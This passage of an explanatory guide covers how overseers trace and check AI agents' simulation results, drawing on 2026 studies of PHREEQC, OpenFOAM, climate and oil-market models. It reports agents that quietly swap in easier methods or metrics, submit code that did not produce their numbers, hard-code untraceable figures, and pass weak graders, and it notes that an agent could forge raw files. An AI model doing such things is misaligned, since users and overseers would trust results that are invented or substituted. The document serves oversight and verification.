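A result from a substituted method is harder to spot than an invented one because the agent did calculate something. In one *PRBench* task, the requested method computes how protons and neutrons arrange themselves in a nucleus. The particles create the field they move in, so the program has to keep updating the field until it stops changing. The agent instead solved the much easier problem of a single particle in a fixed field. Its binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably close to the correct values, so anyone who checked only the binding energies would have accepted the run. But the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million.

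An agent can also substitute a formula for a simulation. Smooth, steady flow between two flat plates has an exact solution, a parabolic velocity profile. An agent that writes this profile into its results file will be right about the empty channel without running a solver, but its answer will stay the same if the user adds an obstacle. An overseer who tests the agent only on cases with known formulas will miss the substitution. The agents in the two *OSWorld-Science* runs mentioned at the start also skipped the solver.

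The program an agent submits may not be the one that produced its numbers. A statistics task in *OSWorld-Science* asked for a reusable analysis routine, but the automatic grader checked only that the file was large enough. It accepted a 639-byte file that contained only comments. It also accepted a program that looked like code for the statistics package SAS, although the agent had computed the numbers with a Python library. Similarly, a simulator input file may not have produced the results that accompany it, and running the file is the surest way to find out.

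Agents also substitute easier measurements for the required ones. In the gravitational-wave study, Claude Opus 4.7 measured the accuracy of its waveform model on 20 samples and GPT-5.4 Mini on 64, although the task required the full validation set. Three other agents replaced the required root-mean-square error with a kind of average absolute error. The average absolute error is never larger than the root-mean-square error, so this swap tends to make the model look more accurate. For errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3 and the root-mean-square error is about 4.6.

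Islam and colleagues dealt with both problems by ignoring the agents' own scores. A separate process ran each submitted model on the full validation set, using fixed scoring code that the agents could read but not change.

Even a substitution that an agent records in its log can mislead someone who reads only the report. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group operates for Earth science. In one, an agent analysing a group of climate simulations lost access to a high-resolution version of a model, used a different version, and correctly logged the change. But the results then described a different set of simulations from the one requested, and a reader of the report alone wouldn't have known.

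### A correct value that the agent misread

The most detailed evidence on misreading comes from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on PHREEQC, a geochemistry program that simulates chemical reactions in water. Most of the 158 multiple-choice questions had options that differed only in the last digit, so an agent had to run the simulation to answer them.

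PHREEQC writes its results to a report that can exceed 800,000 characters. In one version of the test, the software around the agent pasted the report into the conversation, shortening it if necessary. In the other, it saved the report as a file, as many agent systems now do with long outputs, and gave the agent a table of contents. The agent then had to open the sections it wanted. In both versions, the agent could also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a second file, which shows more digits than the report.

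One question asks for the pH after the first step of adding sulfuric acid to pure water. The report gives 2.751, which is the correct option. GPT-5.1 never opened the report and instead took 2.75065 from the file it had defined itself. It truncated this to 2.750, one of the wrong options. In a typical case, the agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750".

To find out where answers went wrong, Zhang and colleagues asked three questions about each attempt with a numerical answer:

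- Did the agent compute the correct value, meaning that one of its own simulations printed it?
- If so, did the agent see the value in any output it received?
- If it saw the value, did it answer with it?

PHREEQC always gives the same result for the same input, so the researchers could reproduce the agent's runs by rebuilding each input file as it stood at the time and running it again. They replayed 11,007 simulator calls this way and compared 5,009 of the replays with the original reports. Of these, 4,971 were identical, and the other 38 differed only in the order of their lines.

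These are the results for GPT-5.2. The last column multiplies the three rates before it.

| How the agent received the report | Never opened the report | Computed the value | Saw it, if computed | Used it, if seen | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | 0% | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| As a file | 60% | 63% | 91% | 82% | 47% |
| As a file, with a reminder to round correctly | 55% | 66% | 89% | 82% | 48% |
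| As a file, with a note that the report is authoritative | 0% | 63% | 95% | 99% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often in every version, but it saw and used the value less often when the report was in a file. In a stricter comparison, the researchers paused GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation, then continued each run both with the report in the conversation and with it in a file. The model answered 71 percent of questions correctly in the first case and 62 percent in the second.

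The reminder to round correctly didn't help. In 17 of the 25 cases where rounding and cutting off the extra digits led to different options, GPT-5.2 still chose the one it got by cutting. Under the other instruction, the agent had to treat the report as the authoritative source and not answer from its own files. GPT-5.2 then always opened the report, and the rounding problem disappeared. The same instruction raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73 to 82 percent.

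These models are several generations old, and the GPT models ran without a reasoning setting, so current agents may do better. The problem also varies between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of its attempts and cut the number wrongly in 1 of 35 cases.

The difference between a pH of 2.750 and 2.751 would rarely matter outside a multiple-choice test. A more serious mistake in the study was that the agent sometimes answered from a file of its own that contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of a substance's activity instead of its concentration. A specification can prevent both mistakes by naming the output file, quantity and unit for every number the agent will report.

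An agent can also attach the wrong meaning to a number it has calculated correctly. In an *OSWorld-Science* task on aligning two satellite images, Claude Fable 5.1 reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels, but that was the error at the four points it had used to make the alignment. The error at 104 independent points was 216 pixels.

Errors in processing the output can be subtler. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe an agent that calculated the water balance of large river basins without accounting for the share of each grid cell that is land. Its values were within a few percent of the reference, close enough for the figure to look right.

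### How a scorer recomputed urban wind results

In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce a benchmark that scores agents on whether someone else can recompute their numbers. The agents simulate wind around buildings with OpenFOAM and submit their results with the raw output, a record of the commands they ran, and a file that links each reported number to its source.

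Each task is worth 100 points. Up to 60 are for structure, which means that the required files exist, a program can read them, and they refer to one another properly. The other 40 depend on the numbers. A separate program awards them after the agent has stopped, using reference results that the agent never sees. For one task on the incoming wind, it does four things:

1. It checks that the raw wind profile has the physical form it should have (12 points).
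2. It compares the reported table of values with the raw samples (8 points).
3. It recalculates the main result (5 points).
4. It compares the values with the reference (15 points).

Recalculating the main result requires more than the result itself. In a similar task, the agent reports the error in the incoming wind speed, giving each measuring point a weight equal to the height interval it represents. Suppose three points represent intervals of 2, 4 and 10 metres and have errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 metres per second. The weighted root-mean-square error is

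√[(2 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.1²) / 16] ≈ 0.14 metres per second

An agent that forgot the weights would report 0.19. The scorer can tell the two apart only if it has the heights and wind speeds as well as the final figure.

The researchers ran 30 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent with ordinary tools got at least 60 points on 28 of them, but it earned points for its numbers on only 6. An overseer who checked only that every file was present and properly linked would have approved nearly all of its work.

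An agent's numbers can score zero even if they are correct. In a task comparing three heating conditions, the agent completed all three simulations but left the first one's raw wind speeds out of its list of evidence. The scorer couldn't recalculate the reported figure, which may have been correct, so it gave no points.

The same model earned points for its numbers on 17 tasks when it worked inside WindPilot, a system that checks the work while the agent can still fix it. WindPilot reads the settings from the solver files and compares reported values with raw samples. It also checks each file's *hash*, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. When these automatic checks pass, a language model judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

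One task required wind velocities at 52 points and 20 different times. The agent's table had only one set of values per point, so it couldn't be used to check how the wind changed over time. WindPilot detected that the time dimension was missing, and the agent exported the data again from its existing output. WindPilot scored 90 on this task, compared with 30 for the ordinary agent.

Telling the agent what it had to deliver did not raise its average score. An earlier version of WindPilot put the requirements in the prompt and gave each task its own computing environment, but it didn't check the work. It averaged 62.3 points on the 28 tasks that both it and the ordinary agent completed, compared with 62.6 for the ordinary agent. The average rose to 70.5 in the version that added the checks and the review, and to 72.5 in the full system. The automatic checks took an average of about 21 seconds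 per task.

The evidence covers one model and one attempt per task. Most of the improvement was in tasks about the incoming wind, where 8 of 13 earned points for their numbers, up from 0. For the longer simulations of flow around buildings, the increase was smaller, from 6 to 8 of 16.

### A procedure for tracing numbers

These studies suggest a procedure that a person or a program can follow for any report based on simulations.

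1. **List every number in the report.** Include the numbers in figures and tables, and words that stand for numbers, such as "doubled" or "negligible".
2. **Find the run behind each number.** Ask the agent for the run, the output file, and the line or column, and then open the file. Searching for the value alone can mislead, because the same digits may belong to another quantity.
3. **Confirm the configuration.** Compare the settings saved with that run with the specification. Check that the output is from the final version of the setup and not from an earlier one.
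4. **Recompute the number from the raw output.** Use a script that the agent didn't write. For the numbers that decide the conclusion, run the saved configuration again and start from the new output.
5. **Mark the result.** Each number is either confirmed, different when recomputed, or untraceable. An untraceable number should come out of the report or carry a clear label.

The agent should save what the tracing procedure needs as it works, because reconstructing it afterwards is slow and sometimes impossible. The output bundles from the Italian vaccination study contain most of this material. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend hashes and a machine-readable history of each dataset in W3C PROV, a standard format.

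WindPilot sometimes tidies an agent's files, for example by correcting task numbers, and then has to update their hashes. It updates a hash only if the old one matched the file before the edit. Updating a hash that didn't match would make an outdated file look as if it belonged to the latest run.

The agent's written account is a poor substitute for the files. Islam and colleagues searched the work logs of 13 agent configurations for 21 patterns that would indicate a negative result. They found none in the logs of nine configurations, although some of the logs ran to thousands of words. A search like this can miss unusual wording, but a long log doesn't guarantee that the agent recorded what went wrong.

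How closely a recomputed number should match depends on the simulator. PHREEQC should reproduce the reported number exactly. A simulation with random events will match only within its statistical error unless the overseer reuses the seed. Even with the same seed, parallel computing can cause small differences.

Some digits mean nothing even when they are reproducible. Zhang and colleagues dropped 17 of their original 200 questions because the digit that decided the answer changed when they tightened the solver's tolerance or altered its step settings. If digits in a reported number change under the same test, the agent should give fewer digits.

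### An example with three numbers

Suppose a city asks an agent whether a planned tower would make the entrance to a nearby station too windy. The agent reports: "With the tower, the average wind speed at the entrance is 5.0 metres per second, 25 percent higher than today. The entrance will be uncomfortably windy for 6 percent of the year."

The specification says to simulate six minutes of wind and ignore the first two, while the flow is still developing. The overseer finds two completed runs. The output gives the average wind speed at the entrance for each minute:

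| Run | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Minute 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tower | 2.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Without the tower | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The two configurations have the same incoming wind, mesh and solver settings, and differ only in the tower. The average for minutes 3 to 6 with the tower is 5.0 metres per second, so the first number is correct.

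The second number, a 25 percent increase, is wrong. Without the tower, the wind speed averages 4.6 over minutes 3 to 6, which makes the increase about 9 percent. The agent's 25 percent implies a speed of 4.0 without the tower, which is the average over all six minutes. The agent left out the first two minutes of the run with the tower but included them in the run without it.

No run produced the third number. Calculating how often the entrance is too windy would require simulations for several wind directions and a record of the local weather, but both runs have wind from the west. The overseer searches the agent's scripts and finds 0.06 typed in as a constant, with the comment "typical for this kind of site".

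| Reported | Source | Recomputed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 metres per second | Run with the tower, minutes 3 to 6 | 5.0 | Confirmed |
| 25 percent higher | Both runs, but over different periods | 9 percent | Different |
| 6 percent of the year | A constant in a script | Not possible | Untraceable |

From the corrected report, the city would learn that the tower raises the average wind speed at the entrance by about 9 percent when the wind is from the west. It wouldn't learn how often the entrance will be uncomfortable, which is closest to what it wanted to know, though more runs could answer that.

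### What tracing cannot establish

A number can pass every step of this tracing and still be wrong. In the urban wind task with three heating conditions, the agent inside WindPilot first used the wrong heat flow at the ground, then reran all three simulations after the review caught the error. It scored 85, with full points for its raw evidence, table of values and recalculated result. It missed the last 15 points, which in the incoming wind task are given for agreement with the reference. If the two tasks are scored alike, the agent's result was fully traceable but didn't match the reference. The graphene model whose surface filled in half a second would also have passed, because that figure was in its output.

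Tracing also depends on who controls the records. An agent that can write to the output folder can put an invented "raw" file there, and a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed. Rerunning the saved configuration exposes this kind of forgery. If that takes too much compute, the records need to come from a program that the agent can't edit, like the one that keeps the run register.

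The procedure starts from the numbers in the report, so it can't find runs that the agent left out. It also can't show whether the inputs to a run were measured or assumed. If the agent had entered a guess for the incoming wind speed, the reported 5.0 metres per second would still trace back to a run.

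## Telling a finding from an assumption that was put in

Suppose the agent in the wind example guessed an incoming wind speed that was 20 percent too high. Wind speeds around buildings rise roughly in proportion to the incoming wind, so the simulation would give 5.0 metres per second at the station entrance instead of about 4.2. The tower's 9 percent effect would hardly change, because both runs used the same guess. The simulation therefore supports the 9 percent figure, but the 5.0 comes largely from the agent's guess.

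*Assumption laundering* happens when an agent assumes an input, a simulator transforms it, and the agent cites the output as independent support. It is a form of result laundering that tracing can't detect. The Italian vaccination study would have been an example if the agent had hidden the vaccination rates it chose.

### A 50 percent price rise from one assumption

Suppose a government will release oil from its emergency reserves if a disruption would raise the price by more than 30 percent. It asks an agent what would happen if the world lost 5 percent of its oil supply.

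The price rises until buyers have cut back, and other producers have pumped more, by enough to close the gap. The *combined elasticity* is the percentage of supply that these two responses make up for each 1 percent rise in price. So

price rise = supply loss ÷ combined elasticity

The agent assumes a combined elasticity of 0.1, runs a market simulator whose formula uses that value, and reports that "the simulation shows a price rise of 50 percent". With an elasticity of 0.4, the same simulator would have given 12.5 percent.

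| Supply loss | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 8% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Both 0.1 and 0.4 could be reasonable, because buyers and producers can adjust much more over several years than over a few weeks. For a 5 percent loss, the government's decision changes at an elasticity of 5 ÷ 30, or about 0.17. To decide, it needs evidence on whether the elasticity over the next few months is above or below 0.17, which more runs at 0.1 can't provide.

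The formula also assumes that the market responds in a straight line. Economists often assume instead that the elasticity stays constant as the price rises. In that case, with an elasticity of 0.1, a 5 percent loss raises the price by 67 percent.

### What a simulator adds to its inputs

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that a claim gains no justification just by passing through a tool. In the paper's main example, an agent asks a "risk expert" tool to assess a task. The tool is another language model, and it answers "High risk". The software records this answer as it would a sensor reading, and the agent treats it as evidence, although nobody has observed anything new about the task.

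They define the justification for a claim as a set of observations and the rules of inference that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the claim only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. *Semantic laundering* occurs when a step adds neither, but the system then treats a weakly supported claim as strongly supported.

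Researchers have concluded that circular justification is unavoidable when a system treats the agent's statements and the tools' results as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets statements from language models influence which claims count as established. A better language model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still produce claims instead of observations.

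Romanchuk and Bondar argue from definitions, without an experiment, and one of the definitions is questionable. They don't let the quality of a source count toward justification, but an adviser with a measured record of being right does provide some evidence, whether it is a person or a program.

Their remedy is to label each tool as an observer (such as a sensor), a computation (such as sorting) or a generator (such as a language model). A computation's results can count as observations because it only transforms observations, but a generator's results never can. A simulator looks like a computation, but if an agent feeds it a guess, a system that relies on the tool's label will accept the transformed guess as an observation. The label therefore has to depend on the inputs as well as the tool.

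The argument fits Beisbart and Norton's view that a simulation yields only what follows from its setup. But a verified simulator is a validated rule of inference, so by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition it can add justification. It justifies the claim that if these inputs and equations are right, this result follows. In the oil example, anyone could work out that claim by division, but a more complex model can produce a surprising result.

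The closure of the Strait of Hormuz provides an example. The strait is the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's oil passed through it until war with Iran closed it at the end of February 2026. Kilian, Plante and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the 2026 Iran War on U.S. Inflation*, simulated several versions of the closure with a model of the world economy. These are their average prices for a barrel of American crude oil if the strait stayed closed for three quarters of a year, starting from $60:

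| Assumptions | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| World loses 20% of its supply, and people expect the closure to last three quarters | $103 | $132 | $167 |
| World loses 15% | $93 | $104 | $115 |
| People expect the closure to last ten quarters | $122 | $132 | $147 |

The last row is surprising because when people expect a longer closure, the price starts higher but peaks $20 lower. This is probably because people who expect a long shortage use their stored oil more slowly, which leaves more for later. That behavior was not entered directly as an input, and an overseer could look for it in data on oil stocks.

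The dollar figures still depend on the inputs, one of which is how easily the economy can use capital, such as machinery, in place of oil. Kilian and colleagues set this input to 0.105 because that value makes the model reproduce the past volatility of oil prices. Some evidence therefore supports their value, whereas the agent in the oil example simply picked 0.1.

A simulation can also help show that an assumption is wrong. With a 20 percent supply loss and an elasticity of 0.1, the simple formula predicts a price rise of 200 percent, from $60 to $180. The actual average for March 2026 was $91, so at least one of the inputs, or the formula itself, must be wrong for the first month. The new justification comes from the observed price, but using that price to test the assumptions required first working out what they imply.

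### Sixteen models and a rule about numbers

Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, had a language model coordinate other people's models to study the same closure. The main analysis drew on 16 models of oil, gas, shipping, water, helium, fertilizer and the wider economy. It covered five scenarios:

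- A: a short closure with limited fighting
- B: a long closure with limited fighting
- C: a short closure with wider escalation
- D: a long closure with wider escalation
- E: the destruction of Gulf desalination plants, a major gas complex and oil terminals

The system runs the models in layers, with models of individual commodities before those of the whole economy, so that it can pass prices from one layer to the next. The researchers also repeated the analysis for each of eight weeks as news came in.

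A human analyst has to approve the work after the language model writes the scenarios, after it extracts the input parameters, and after it drafts the report. The central rule is that the language model "generates no quantitative results", so it must copy every reported figure unchanged from a model run. The software records the path from each figure back through the run's output, its input and the extracted parameter to the text of the scenario.

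This is a strong safeguard against invented output, but the recorded path ends in text the language model wrote. For each scenario, the language model writes a timeline and then extracts numbers for the length of the disruption, production losses, price paths, rerouting costs and infrastructure damage. The rule therefore controls the outputs of the economic models but not all of their inputs.

At the second checkpoint, an analyst reviews the extracted numbers before they go into the models. This helps, but the analyst's approval adds evidence only if it involves comparing the numbers with a source. Golden and colleagues acknowledge that the checkpoints may not remove a systematic bias in the extraction, and they haven't measured that bias.

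The weekly news summaries follow a stricter rule that every figure must come from a specific article or official data series. This works for events that have already happened, but not for estimates of how much damage a future escalation will do.

The threat to the Gulf's desalination plants was an assumption, although Golden and colleagues present it as one of the effects their analysis revealed. They explain that, by design, the threat appears only under escalation, because it requires a scenario that stipulates damage to infrastructure. In Scenario C, desalination capacity falls by 30 percent, 9 to 13 percent of water demand goes unmet, and about 30 million people are affected. The 30 percent may also have been an assumption. The water models could add an estimate of how many people such damage would affect.

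Scenario E was supposed to go further by having a water model calculate the shortage and pass it to the models of the whole economy. No water model ran for that scenario, so the system fell back on the value that the language model had extracted. The economic results still trace back to runs, but the water shortage used in them was not simulated.

### Four models, one oil price

In Scenario C, four models show the same 58.3 percent rise in the oil price: a Federal Reserve oil model, the energy model POLES-JRC, and two models of the whole economy, MPSGE.jl and pycge. Golden and colleagues warn that this agreement is mechanical, because the system passed the price from the commodity layer to the economy-wide models, so those two could not have shown a different rise.

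Passing the price along doesn't fully explain POLES-JRC's figure, because POLES-JRC is in the same layer as the Federal Reserve model, and models in a layer run at the same time. The two may have used similar formulas with the same inputs. Either way, an overseer should count the four as one source until someone shows otherwise.

The models' names also make them seem more independent than they were. When the full software for a model isn't available, the system runs a simplified formula, calibrated to published research, under the original model's name. Golden and colleagues label these stand-ins "Real (MVP)" in their inventory and say that most models in the run were of this kind. Four of the five models that ran in every scenario have this label.

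POLES-JRC also has the label, and the inventory describes its role as an "elasticity price impulse". The stand-in may therefore do little more than the division in the oil example, but a reader who sees the name would assume it has the full model's detail. Golden and colleagues caution that the results are order-of-magnitude estimates, but someone who quotes a single figure with the model's name will probably leave out that caution.

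Shared inputs can also determine whether models show a gain or a loss. In Scenario C, both economy-wide models show the Gulf producers gaining about 2.5 to 2.7 percent of GDP, which Golden and colleagues attribute to higher oil prices. In *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, Veetil and Vemmarath (2026) built a separate model in which the closure blocks shipments and prices stay fixed. In that model, Gulf exporters lose more than 10 percent of GDP, even with some oil leaving by pipeline.

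Two of the three models show a gain, but both were given the same oil price, so their agreement is weak evidence against the one that shows a loss. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team represented the closure. A price rise helps any exporter that can still sell oil, while blocked shipments at fixed prices can only hurt exporters. The real closure both raised prices and blocked shipments. Saudi Arabia could send about 4 million barrels a day by pipeline to the Red Sea and sell them at higher prices, while Iraq and Kuwait had to cut production.

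### An outlier and three gas prices

In Scenario A, the mildest of the five, pycge calculated that the closure would reduce world GDP by 15.7 percent, ten to a hundred times the loss in any other model. The system flagged the figure, an analyst approved a rerun of the model, and the new result was 0.157 percent. Golden and colleagues plot the new value and keep the old one in the record, but do not explain the difference.

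Keeping both values is good practice. But without knowing what caused the problem, an overseer can't tell whether it also affected pycge's results in the other four scenarios. The rerun was also selective, since probably nobody would have repeated the run if it had given a wrong but ordinary figure such as 0.3 percent.

The models also gave different figures for gas. In Scenarios B and C, the price rose by 21 percent in one model, about 51 percent in another, and 126.4 percent in the electricity and economy-wide models. These figures measure three different things: the price of gas for future delivery, the price of liquefied gas delivered by ship, and the price at a domestic trading hub. Golden and colleagues rightly report them separately, because their average, 66 percent, doesn't describe any of the three prices.

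Two shipping models, by contrast, gave conflicting results for the same quantity. In one, the world's fleet lost 31.2 percent of its effective capacity, and in the other it lost none. An overseer should therefore check whether models define a quantity the same way before concluding that their results conflict or confirm each other.

Even with the gas prices separated, one of them may be implausible. Kilian and colleagues expect American gas prices to stay largely insulated from the crisis because export terminals can ship only a limited amount. If the domestic hub is American, its 126.4 percent price rise needs an explanation.

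### Varying the assumed inputs

Sensitivity analysis is the most direct way to test whether a conclusion is a finding or an assumption that was put in. The overseer lists every input the agent assumed, varies each over the range the evidence allows, and notes where the conclusion changes. In Kilian and colleagues' simulations, reducing the assumed supply loss from 20 to 15 percent cuts the peak price increase by about half, from $107 to $55. Anyone who quotes the $167 peak price should therefore also state that it assumes a 20 percent supply loss.

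The listed inputs may not include everything that matters. A month earlier, Kilian, Plante and Richter had published results for the same three-quarter closure in *What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz means for the global economy*. They also assumed a 20 percent loss and a starting price of $60, but their peak was $132. Something else in the setup must account for the extra $35.

The test can also show whether an apparent discovery came from the inputs. Golden and colleagues emphasize that the largest oil price rise didn't occur in the most destructive scenario. The Federal Reserve model's figure was 60.5 percent in Scenario B and 48.4 percent in Scenario E, where major oil terminals are destroyed. In a simple elasticity formula, a supply loss one quarter larger in B than in E would produce the whole difference. An overseer should look up the loss that the language model extracted for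 each scenario, then rerun all five scenarios with the same loss. If the ranking of price rises disappears, it came from the scenario texts.

A result that never changes needs the same scrutiny. The fertilizer price index rises by about 23.8 percent wherever a model calculates it, and Golden and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is robust. That may be right, but the index would also rise by the same amount each time if every scenario used the same production loss as an input.

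Varying one input at a time misses the effects of changing several together. In the table for the oil example, going from a 3 percent loss at an elasticity of 0.4 to an 8 percent loss at 0.1 raises the price increase from 7.5 to 80 percent. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs with three values each require 59,049 runs. The overseer can start with the inputs that have the least evidence behind them and the most influence on the decision.

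*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a very large analysis leaves something out. Some uncertainties, such as whether the public will accept a new technology, may have no parameter in the model. The report should list these in words, so that a long table of runs doesn't make the result look more certain than it is.

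### Counting sources and looking for a possible surprise

To count independent sources, the overseer traces each agreeing result back to its data, equations and assumed inputs. Results count as one source if the same shared input decides the answer in each. Golden and colleagues also ran their system with different language models in charge, and the four that completed the work gave the same overall picture of the crisis. All four used the same news, scenario definitions and economic models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the picture is correct. An overseer could still use these runs to measure bias in the extraction by comparing the input numbers that each language model chose.

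The specification should already state which result would have changed the agent's conclusion, and the overseer should check that the setup allowed that result. In the water example, no run could have shown that escalation leaves desalination plants undamaged, because the damage was written into the scenario. A run could have shown that stored water was enough to prevent a shortage, if the model included stored water.

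One of Veetil and Vemmarath's conclusions could more easily have come out differently. They found that exporters lose more than importers, relative to GDP, at all 12 of the sea passages they studied. Their rules let buyers and sellers look for new partners on the same terms, so the difference comes largely from trade patterns. Many exporters depend on one commodity and one passage, while importers usually have other suppliers. But the simulation keeps prices fixed, which prevents exporters from earning more on what they can still sell, so the result needs testing in a version where prices can rise.

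Elder and colleagues suggest trying to prove the following about any result before accepting it:

- A bug caused it.
- Different but reasonable inputs would remove it.
- A different but reasonable way of representing the system would remove it.
- Nobody can explain it by a mechanism in the real world.
- Another explanation fits just as well.

The agent's 50 percent price rise depends on the elasticity put into the model, and a value of 0.4 reduces it to 12.5 percent. Veetil and Vemmarath also find that closing Hormuz, the Suez Canal and the Bab-el-Mandeb strait together costs about a tenth less than the sum of the costs of closing each one separately. Suez and Bab-el-Mandeb lie on the same route, so a ship already stopped at one can't be stopped again at the other. This result is better supported, because a reader can check that explanation on a map without trusting the model.

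### Keeping the condition attached to the number

It is fine to assume an input if the report states the assumption alongside the result. *Fueling Inflation Risks* (Baumeister, Clark and Huber, 2026) openly assumes that oil stocks in developed economies fall to their record low by the end of June 2026, stay there for a year, and then partly recover. Its model then estimates a range of possible oil prices under this assumption, with the probability of a price above $200 a barrel reaching 28 percent at the end of 2027.

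Baumeister and colleagues describe this as a hypothetical worst case, not a forecast. Someone who quotes "a 28 percent chance of $200 oil" leaves out the condition that oil stocks follow the assumed path. If that path had a one in ten chance of happening, and oil could not reach $200 otherwise, the overall probability would be 2.8 percent.

The scenario put Brent crude, the main international benchmark, at $140 in October 2026, and the actual price was $125. By 2 December, Gulf shipping had largely recovered and Brent cost about $96, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). The lower price doesn't refute the model's if-then claim, because the scenario assumes that oil stocks stay at their record low until mid-2027. To test that claim, someone would have to run the model with the actual stock levels and compare its prices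 with the real ones.

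## Choosing who checks, and how much

Most of the checks described so far would take somebody's time, including rerunning the oil model with the actual stock levels. An overseer can assign a check to the agent itself, a second AI model, an ordinary program or a domain expert, or have someone repeat the work. These options differ in cost and in how many of the agent's mistakes the checker is likely to repeat. The costs below are rough.

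| Checker | Cost | Good at catching | Errors it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Cents | Crashes and slips that produce an error message | Nearly all, including a misread request |
| A second AI model | Cents to a few dollars | Contradictions between the request, the setup and the report | Misconceptions common among models |
| Fixed program code | Hours or days to write, then almost nothing | Untraceable numbers, failed balances, departures from the specification | Errors in a specification that the agent wrote |
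| A domain expert | Hours of skilled work | A wrong question, an unsuitable model, implausible assumptions | Few, unless the agent's explanation sways the expert |
| A rerun of the saved configuration | The computing time of the original run | Invented or altered figures | Every error in the configuration |
| A new setup built from the original question | Computing time plus the work of setting it up | Setup errors and choices that change the answer | Few if a person builds it, many if the same model does |

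### The agent as its own checker

Agents routinely repair their own code. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) measured how these repairs affect the results. They gave six language models seven tasks in analysing the output of an Earth system model, such as working out the water balance of six river basins. Each language model attempted every task four times by writing its own Python code, and four times when it could only choose from 24 validated tools and specify how to connect them. Whenever a run crashed, the language model received the error message and could attempt up to three repairs.

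| Outcome of 168 runs | Correct | Silent failure | Obviously wrong | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own code, first attempt | 9 | 27 | 21 | 111 |
| Own code, after repairs | 15 | 66 | 37 | 50 |
| Validated tools, first attempt | 137 | 8 | 0 | 23 |
| Validated tools, after repairs | 143 | 8 | 3 | 14 |

The repairs got 61 of the 111 crashed scripts to finish, but only six of those gave a correct result, and 39 became silent failures. The silent failure rate for the models' own code therefore rose from 16 to 39 percent. If an overseer discarded every crash and every obviously wrong result, 25 percent of the remaining results would have been correct before the repairs and 19 percent after them.

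An error message can show why a script stopped, but not whether it was calculating the right thing. In one case, GPT-5's script ran without an error but didn't account for some coastal grid cells being partly ocean. Its averages were only 1 to 2 percent off, and its figure looked right.

The success rate of about 5 percent probably understates how often the models' own code was right. A run counted as correct only if its numbers exactly matched a reference, which came from a hand-built workflow that apparently used the same tools. A script that used a different but defensible method would have been marked wrong. But the same rule applied before and after the repairs, so the strict scoring doesn't explain the rise in silent failures.

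Asking an agent to review work of its own that already runs may not help much either. In the repair experiment with MOOSE input files, GPT-5.4's score hardly changed after it checked its own work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs for steps of scientific problems and then review each program eight times. It flagged about 26 percent of the defective programs and 18 percent of the correct ones, so a flag was only weak evidence of a defect. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, flagged 73 percent of the defective programs and 36 percent of the correct ones. The two models also differ in ways unrelated to which one wrote the code, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of self-review alone.

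### Moving steps into fixed code

In the Earth system study, the tools handled unit conversion, averaging over areas and similar steps that the models' own scripts had gotten wrong. All eight silent failures that occurred when models used the tools came from one small model, o4-mini. In the water balance task, for example, it read "1985–1989" as two years instead of five.

Taverniers and colleagues divided the work similarly for their underground carbon storage simulations. The language model interprets the request, writes any part of the input file that no rule covers, and proposes repairs. Ordinary code sizes the mesh, converts units, assigns materials to layers, builds the injection schedule, and calculates the starting pressures in the rock and wells.

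Taverniers and colleagues tested this on two problems, with ten attempts per problem in each configuration. They counted a simulation as accepted only if it finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request.

| Configuration | Valid file format | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and example files | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that also corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
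| With code that also calculates starting conditions and well settings | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documentation helped the model write valid files but not get the physics right. Before the last step, all ten attempts at one problem had the wrong starting pressure and temperature. The researchers had used both problems while developing the code, so 20 out of 20 isn't a success rate to expect on a new problem. Each new kind of physics also needs new rules.

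Fixed checks miss errors that nobody wrote a rule for. In another test, the researchers put seven defects into a valid input file, one at a time, and turned off the checks that normally come before a run. The simulator or the later physics checks stopped five, but two got through. One gave the solid rock a negative density, which the density check missed because it covered only the fluid. The other made the sealing layer as permeable as the storage rock. Each value in that file was physically possible, so finding the error meant comparing each layer with the request.

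A check can also be weaker than its name suggests. One of the system's permeability checks passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. An overseer should find out exactly what each check compares.

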